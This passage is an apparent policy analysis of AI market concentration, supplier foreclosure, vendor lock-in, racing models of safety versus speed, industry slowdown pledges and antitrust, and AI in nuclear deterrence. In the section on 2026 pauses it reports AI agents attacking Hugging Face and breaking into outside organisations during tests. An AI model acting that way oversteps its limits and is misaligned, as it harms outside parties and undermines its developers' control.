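Computing power is probably a better guide to what each country could do, and it is much less evenly divided. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other six G7 members together had 79,000.

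A country without its own frontier models can buy them abroad, but the seller's government might later restrict, degrade or cut off the service. A country that avoids foreign models to escape that risk may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues use this dilemma to argue for a joint project among middle-sized powers, so they have a reason to stress it. But competition among American developers would not protect a country from an American government decision that bound them all.

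### When a supplier competes with its customers

Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies that make programming tools, and Claude Code competes with those tools. A developer in this position could weaken its competitors without charging them more, by giving them slower or less reliable service, limiting how much text they can send, or withholding new features. Economists call it *foreclosure* when a supplier shuts out competitors by using its control of something they need.

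Whether a developer profits from giving a competitor worse service depends on where the competitor's users go. Suppose the developer earns $20 a month from each user of its own tool and $5 a month in access fees from each user of the competing tool. If worse service drives 100,000 users away from the competing tool, the developer loses $500,000 a month in fees. If 40,000 of them move to its own tool, it earns $800,000 a month from them, for a net gain of $300,000. It needs at least 25,000 of them to switch to avoid a loss.

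Besanson models this choice with one developer and several competing applications that all need its model:

1. The developer sets an access fee and decides how good a service to give its own application and the others.
2. The other companies see these terms and decide whether to enter the market.
3. Every company that enters invests in its application and sets a price, and customers choose among the applications.

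An application's quality is *a* times the quality of the model service plus (1 − *a*) times the company's own work. The developer gives its own application better service than the others if

a·m·S·(1 − S + s) > f·r·e / q.

Here *m* is the developer's profit per customer on its own application, *S* is that application's market share and *s* is each competitor's share. The access fee is *f*, the quality of service that competitors get is *q*, and the probability that a competitor enters is *r*. If *q* improves by 1%, *r* rises by *e* per cent.

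The left side is what the developer gains by winning customers for its own application, and the right side is what it loses in access fees. The gap in service is larger when applications depend heavily on the model and when the developer's own application is very profitable. It is smaller when access fees are high or competitors are quick to leave. Poor service also does harm indirectly by drawing customers away from a company's application, which gives the company less reason to improve it.

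A gap in service does not prove that the developer has made its competitors' service worse. The 1 − *S* in the formula is the gain from improving the developer's own application, which would exist even without competitors. Only the *s* comes from taking customers from a competitor by serving it badly, which gains little when each competitor is small.

The model's weakest assumption is that there is only one supplier. In the dollar example, a tool with a million users might switch to another developer's AI model if it received bad service. It would keep most of its users, and the first developer would lose $5 million a month in fees and gain hardly any customers. Besanson accepts that foreclosure is less attractive where software makes it easy to switch between AI models. The danger is greatest when an application is built around one AI model's features, or when all the leading developers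 treat competing applications equally badly.

There is little evidence that developers favour their own applications over other companies' products that use the same models. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over other tools that use Claude. Some customers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse and suspected that Anthropic was diverting computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and an ordinary shortage of capacity would have looked much the same to customers. An auditor could test for favouritism by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and its paid interface for several months, then comparing speed and errors.

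A developer can also keep its best model from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, when it had more than 300,000 business customers. In Besanson's model, a developer benefits more from such a restriction when the restricted AI model is better and when more customers are excluded. He argues that competition in ordinary models does not erode this advantage, but the advantage lasts only until a competitor releases an equally good model, which has often taken only weeks among the leading American companies.

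Mythos Preview is also a poor example of foreclosure, because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic had published a safety reason for restricting access. But a developer could exclude competitors in the same way and give the same reason. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know who had asked for access and why the developer refused them.

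### How openness can free customers or bind them

Companies that build on a model learn which instructions work, where it fails and how to test it. Some of this know-how is useless with another model, so a company may stay with its supplier even when a competitor's model is just as good.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this kind of lock-in with a two-period economic model. In the first period, an established developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its AI model, with options ranging from publishing documentation to releasing the weights. A customer then adapts the AI model for its own application. In the second period, a new developer offers an equally capable AI model for a low fee, and the customer chooses between the two.

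Experience makes the old model cheaper to adapt, and published tools and information make the new one cheaper to adapt. Let *U* be how much the application was used in the first period, *k* how much useful know-how each unit of use creates, and *o* how open the established developer was. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period and are equally open by then, the customer stays when

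k·U ≥ o.

Openness raises both *o* and *U*. It raises *o* because a competitor's customers can also use the published material. It raises *U* because the first model becomes cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. A low fee raises *U* without raising *o*.

The table shows the established developer's most profitable choice in one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5.

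| Know-how per unit of use (k) | Fee | Openness | First-period use | What the customer does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Switches |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays |

When know-how matters little, keeping the customer is expensive, so the developer makes its model fully open, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer go. When know-how matters more, the developer keeps the customer by publishing less. When know-how matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and keeps its model nearly open. The customer then uses the model so much that the customer's experience outweighs anything a competitor can gain from the published material.

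Users of a cheap, open model may still find it hard to switch to another. Alibaba releases the weights of many of its Qwen models and charges customers for running them. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That shows Qwen is widely used, but not how hard it would be for those developers to switch.

Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to be fully open can reduce the total benefit to companies and users. With *k* at 0.26, the developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use would fall from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rise only slightly in the second, and the total benefit would fall by about 3%. But the harmful range is narrow. In this example the rule reduces the total benefit only if *k* is above about 0.257, and the analysis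 stops at 0.267. With *k* at 0.25, the rule would increase the total benefit by about 6%.

Lock-in is probably weaker in practice than in this model, which assumes that the customer ignores the future when deciding how much to use the first developer's product, and that none of the customer's know-how carries over to another product. Real companies can anticipate lock-in and use two suppliers from the start, and some of what they learn about one AI system helps them with the next. They also have good reason to stay able to switch when the best AI system changes every few weeks.

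Where switching is expensive, a developer can offer generous terms at first and worse ones later, which Besanson calls "open early, closed late". If a customer would have to spend $2 million to switch, the developer can let service worsen until the customer is almost $2 million worse off than it would be elsewhere. To win that customer, a new competitor with an equally good model would have to offer a deal that was better by enough to cover the switching cost.

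### OpenAI's dispute over Cursor

On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

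OpenAI's stated reason for pulling its models from Cursor was distrust. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI also sells a programming tool, Codex, so it stood to gain if Cursor became less attractive. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each motive mattered.

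The threat was fairly weak, because Cursor had other suppliers. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A supplier that handled most of the traffic could have done far more damage. Users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Engadget reported that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

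OpenAI let the November deadline pass and then reversed its decision on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, will keep OpenAI's models and get Astra. The new agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

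OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the technology site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to it. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. If that is right, more than a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have gone to the owner of a competitor, which offers Claude in its programming tool. Each could hurt the other by cutting off supply, but would also lose a large customer or a popular product.

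### What competition authorities can reach

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. According to Xu and colleagues, the partnerships differed in how much of the developer the cloud company owned, how much control it had, how the two shared revenue and whether the arrangement was exclusive. These details matter more than whether a partnership exists. For example, an exclusive contract prevents a developer from switching to another cloud company if its current one treats it badly.

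The 2023 review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority focused on AI models and considered computing power only as an obstacle for newcomers. That same year, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But according to Akimitsu's figures, concentration in both the cloud market and the use of models is still below the new threshold.

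Besanson proposes requiring the largest developers to give other companies' applications the same quality of service as their own applications, and to publish their reasons for restricting access to a model. Competition may sometimes have a similar effect. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added Claude to its office software in stages from September 2025. Besanson attributes this to both pressure from competitors and scrutiny under European Union law, though he cannot tell how much each contributed.

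Authorities can do much less about the most concentrated steps. They can block a merger between two cloud companies, but they can't create a second supplier of machines like ASML's or regulate a refinery in another country. Akimitsu therefore expects governments to rely on export controls and on subsidies for new factories and refineries. New capacity takes years to build, and an established supplier can cut its prices to drive a newcomer out. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

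## Whether close competitors cut safety or agree to slow down

Competition between developers keeps AI cheap and stops any one of them from dictating terms, but it might also make them all less careful. Safety tests take time, and a company that is a few weeks ahead could lose its lead by spending those weeks on tests. Several close rivals might therefore be more dangerous than one clear leader. One could also argue that close rivals are safer, because they can slow down together without any of them falling behind.

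### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model of the danger comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has four rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI.
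4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and everybody gets 0 after a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning like that is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

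s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap Δ is larger than *e*.

With an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a follower with 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the follower's capability were only 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

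| Capability gap | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

In this model, two tied teams keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until they have none left, just as two companies with identical products keep cutting prices until they make no profit. Small gaps between teams, which are supposed to keep power divided, are therefore the most dangerous in this model.

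A gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody has measured how much faster a developer would go without precautions, so we can't apply the table to a gap of seven weeks or seven months. If precautions delay a developer by only a few days, a seven-week lead would be large.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

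| | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

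Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't respond to a rival just behind them. AI companies are closer to the right-hand column because they can test one another's released models within hours. They know much less about what their rivals use internally.

Competitors can also change the payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests joint projects and common aims as ways to lower enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise that the winner will share its prize. If two teams agree in advance that the winner keeps three-quarters and the loser gets a quarter, the loser gets a third as much as the winner, so enmity falls from 1 to two-thirds. When both know each other's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 52%. Although the total prize is the same, each team's expected payoff, before they know which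 of them is stronger, is about 44% higher with the agreement.

### When there is no final prize

The model represents competition as a single race with one winner. In the AI market so far, however, the lead among American companies has changed hands every few weeks, and the companies that lost it have kept most of their customers. A company that can take the lead later has less reason to risk everything to win it now.

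This lowers enmity but probably doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of two companies whose models differ by 5% in quality, the follower earns slightly less than a quarter of what the leader does. If the companies care only about profit, their enmity is about 0.76, and with a capability gap of 0.1 the leader would still choose a safety of only 0.13. Companies would also have reason to treat a round as the last one if they believed the first to automate AI research would stay ahead for good.

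Liability helps more. Suppose the winner also has to pay damages worth as much as the prize if its AI causes a disaster. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.1 to 0.6, because a follower that cuts corners to win now risks a loss as large as its possible gain. But a company can't pay more than it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, worries about AI agents that take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion, could in principle pay for that, but not for an engineered pandemic.

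Customers can punish a careless developer much sooner than a court can. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of many rounds in which companies share the market in proportion to their speed, and a company caught ignoring safety gets nothing for that round. Suppose a round is worth $100 million and cutting corners makes a company 50% faster. Against a careful competitor, the company gets $60 million by cutting corners if it isn't caught, and $50 million by being careful. It gains from cutting corners only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If precautions also cost $5 million, the limit rises to one in four. Customers can punish only the failures they notice, such as a model deleting their files, and they would probably not notice that a developer had skipped tests for dangers that have not yet appeared.

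In other repeated races, a company that ignores safety puts itself at risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the more often a company ignores safety, the more likely it is to suffer a serious setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game later based on this kind of race. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and at the end a company that made unsafe moves may lose everything it has earned, including the prize for winning.

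*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out what happens if each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Suppose an unsafe company has a 60% chance of losing everything.

| | Competitor always safe | Competitor always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Each company does best by copying the other, so the same two companies might both cut corners or both be careful, depending on what each expects the other to do. This holds for any probability between about 52% and 92%. Below that range both cut corners, and above it both are careful. The exact limits depend on the size of the prize, but a company's beliefs about its competitor are likely to matter in real races too.

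Amodei thinks those beliefs can be influenced by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that it works best for the leading company. The evidence is one executive's account of his own firm, though it is plausible that companies compete for staff in this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes its competitors race.

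### Why close rivals might slow down together

In the racing model, close rivals have the most to gain from an agreement. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader can expect 0.2 from the race and the follower 0.1. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise fivefold, to 1 and 0.5. With a gap of 0.4, the same agreement would raise their payoffs by only a quarter, because the leader would be fairly safe even without it.

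Slowing down together is harder without an outside authority, since each competitor would like the other to be careful while it goes faster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking companies would still slow down. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. When the better of the two AIs is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits forever.

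A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its competitor's. Call the danger from racing *λ*, the rate at which a disaster would occur. The outcome depends on two limits:

| Danger | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or slowing down together |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Slowing down together, but not always racing |

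The lower limit is the growth in profit that each company gives up when both slow down. The upper limit is what a company gives up by slowing down alone. For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would prefer to slow down together, but neither would want to slow down alone.

Small gaps between competitors make it easier to slow down. In the slow-down strategy, a follower keeps racing until it has caught up, and the leader decides whether to wait. If safety knowledge is not too far behind, the leader waits and the two then advance together. If safety knowledge is very far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would not avoid the danger that already exists.

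If either company is caught breaking the agreement by racing, the other will race too. This threat deters cheating only if cheating is discovered soon enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger of 0.9, slowing down together is worth 0.40 to each company. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the competitor discovers it at once and 0.42 if it never does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore conclude that hidden internal models make restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy helped in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams there had no agreement to check.

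The model leaves out some important difficulties. In it, safety knowledge grows at the same speed whatever the companies do, although real companies carry out much of the safety research themselves. The companies in the model also agree on how dangerous the race is. If one executive thinks the danger is above the lower limit and another thinks it is below, the second will race, and the first will probably have to follow.

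### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with following a common rule in a model of three companies. The companies advance from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms human experts in every science. Each divides its computing power between research on better models, safety work and serving customers. If they race, the advance takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint gain, it takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

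Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until the three companies choose the speed he has assumed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. When only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only to 54% if they keep racing. Each company also races harder when there are more of them.

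His most surprising result is that if every company published its findings immediately and in full, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead by hurrying. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, tied teams take the most risk. The two results are compatible because tied teams in that paper can still win by cutting safety, while companies that share every discovery at once can't gain a lead by rushing. The pressure to cut safety therefore depends both on how far apart companies are now and on whether one can pull ahead.

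Real companies are unlikely to share everything, since equal models would leave them little revenue. As Gan notes, real releases also come late and reach foreign competitors. Diffusion in the industry now takes a few months, so companies still benefit from going first.

An agreement also becomes more fragile as more companies join it. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, there is an 86% chance that three companies all do so, but only a 60% chance that ten do. A long slowdown would require more companies to join, because those behind the frontier would catch up. Some of those companies are Chinese, so a slowdown beyond a certain length would need an agreement between states.

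### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will hold back a model. According to a Semafor report that month, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the racing model predicts, since the leader in that model can be only as safe as its lead allows.

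The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. After a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, said at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents.

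Each company made these decisions alone, usually after something had gone wrong in its own systems. The pauses show that competition does not prevent every delay, but they are weak evidence of whether companies would slow down before an accident. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company also has legal, commercial and regulatory reasons to pause.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a broader plan in which every leading company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and that Elon Musk also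 responded favourably.

Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, companies will delay dangerous models without an agreement. But Meta had been only about two months behind the frontier that spring, so if it stayed out of a pact, it could take customers from the companies that joined.

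Karpf objects that companies should not set their own pace, and that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down. A slowdown does benefit whoever is ahead. It could also make it harder for newcomers to compete, which would keep power divided among the existing leaders.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise between competitors to delay better products looks very much like such an agreement. Each company may decide to slow down for its own reasons, even if it expects the others to do the same, but the companies may not agree with each other to do so.

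Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that within about a week of the September essay, users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the four plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

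Publicly supporting an idea is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and companies that had secretly agreed would be unlikely to announce it. The case could still discourage the detailed discussions an agreement would need, such as how large a training run each company may start and when. Other plaintiffs want the opposite and have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to make them stop developing AI, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

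An agreement between competitors to slow down may still violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Agreements to use common test methods or share reports of security flaws are much easier to defend, because each company remains free to decide what it builds and when.

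Lawyers disagree about whether AI needs new antitrust rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether a joint slowdown would need special protection. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

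### What followed in the autumn

The most visible joint step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as fast as before because each still gains as much from hurrying, though better audits could lower the risk at any given speed.

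On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei wanted better security and alignment first, and said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

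Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next AI model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. And it is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research stronger models.

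Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so customers saw no slowdown.

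These are good reasons to doubt how much Anthropic gave up, but it probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus would be illegal. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

A company's decision to delay training by six weeks while its rivals seem close behind may still be consistent with the racing model, because outsiders can't see its actual lead. If Anthropic's research has sped up as much as METR estimates, the company may have believed it had weeks to spare. It may also expect the race to last for years, which would make a six-week delay matter less.

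Slowing down would probably have a small direct effect on safety. In Gan's example, if all three companies slowed down enough to finish six weeks later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%. One company slowing down alone would reduce it by less, unless the others followed by choice or because a law required it.

Amodei now wants such a law. One of his five principles is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before any company may use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Another would let the authorities block training or release when a model reaches a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. Equal delays could also help keep power divided. If slower research lengthened the doubling time of capability from four months to six, a company with a four-month lead would have 1.6 times its rival's capability instead of twice as much.

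OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how much smarter than people an AI may become, which developers could raise gradually as safety methods improve. They also want common rules, because otherwise a cautious company would lose to a reckless one. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that they don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI would measure capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently. Two companies could therefore accept the same ceiling and disagree about which of them had reached it.

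By early December, the leading companies had publicly agreed that the pace of development was a problem, but not on what the pace should be. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories set two deadlines when they met American officials on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors can also see which models a company is training, they could provide the early detection that a lawful limit on speed would need.

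## Whether near-equal states deter each other

Rival states, unlike rival companies, have no government they can ask to make all of them slow down, so each protects itself, largely by making an attack too dangerous for the others. A state with a small lead in AI could dictate to a well-armed rival only if the lead let it disable the rival's nuclear forces, paralyse the country with a cyber attack, or win a conventional war before the rival could respond.

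### Disabling nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state deters attack through its *second-strike capability*, the ability to strike back with devastating force after a nuclear attack. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to remove this capability. An attacker could find and destroy all the state's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences that stop the retaliation.

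Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI might detect their faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors, but the country that owns the submarines can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

Missile launchers that move by road are more exposed. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can study, and AI could use it to shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. The defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks. These are cheap, so a state with somewhat worse AI can still protect its weapons.

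The attacker has to destroy every launcher at the same moment. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying any one launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is 60% if there are ten, but only 0.6% if there are 100. To have a 95% chance against 100 launchers, it would need a 99.95% chance against each. Real attacks would not be independent, since one trick may hide all the launchers or one flaw may expose them all. Complete success is therefore more likely than 0.6%, but the attacker can't find out in advance whether the launchers share such a trick or flaw, because nobody can rehearse a first strike on its real target.

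Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the attacker open to nuclear retaliation. If the strike destroyed 95% of a country's 600 warheads, 30 would survive, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200. If 95% is instead the chance that the whole strike succeeds, the attacker accepts a one in 20 chance of losing its cities.

Missile defence makes this calculation less reassuring. If it stopped 90% of the 30 surviving warheads, three would get through, and a reckless government might accept that. But that government would have to trust two systems it had never tried against the real enemy, and its rival would probably see the defences going up and build more missiles.

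Nuclear weapons don't prevent all coercion, but they limit what a stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. This is good evidence that power can stay divided between very unequal states if both have nuclear weapons. It doesn't apply to the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons.

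### Cyber attack

Cyber attack may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from AI-guided strikes, but the networks that connect it to the missiles may not be. Here too, the attacker can't test its malware on the real target. A state that fears such an attack can also make retaliation depend less on communications. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government no longer exists. But such precautions can make a launch by mistake more likely.

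Attacks on civilian systems are easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how hackers could switch thermostats on and off to cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think attackers have the advantage because power and water companies often go years without fixing old software. But a country without electricity can still have working missiles. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear force. A country with a small lead in hacking could therefore do terrible damage without being able to dictate terms.

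### A quick conventional war

A fast conventional victory seems the most feasible of the three, because it need not be complete. A state that seized an island in a few days might bet that its rival would not risk nuclear war to take it back. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says he believes China's armed forces want AI for this kind of advantage, so they can decide and act faster than their opponents.

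A better model, however, helps in battle only after armed forces have tested it, fitted it into their equipment and changed how they fight, which usually takes much longer than the breakthrough. Chatham House, the British think tank, cites reports that Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western companies, although Ukraine has no frontier developer. Ukrainian engineers can try a new version at the front and correct it at once. A state whose models are a few months behind could be ahead in using AI, so the measured gap between models is a poor guide to who would win a war.

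### Short windows of advantage

These obstacles protect a follower that has time to respond, and fast progress might not give it any. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could open "windows of vulnerability" if it created new threats faster than states could adapt. Counting from the moment the leader's AI becomes good enough, the window lasts for

time to notice + time to adapt − time the leader needs to prepare an attack.

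Suppose a follower needs two months to notice that its missiles are in danger and another six to disperse them. If the leader needs ten months to plan and test an attack, the follower will have dispersed its missiles before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the leader's preparation to three months, the leader will have five months in which to attack before the follower finishes dispersing them.

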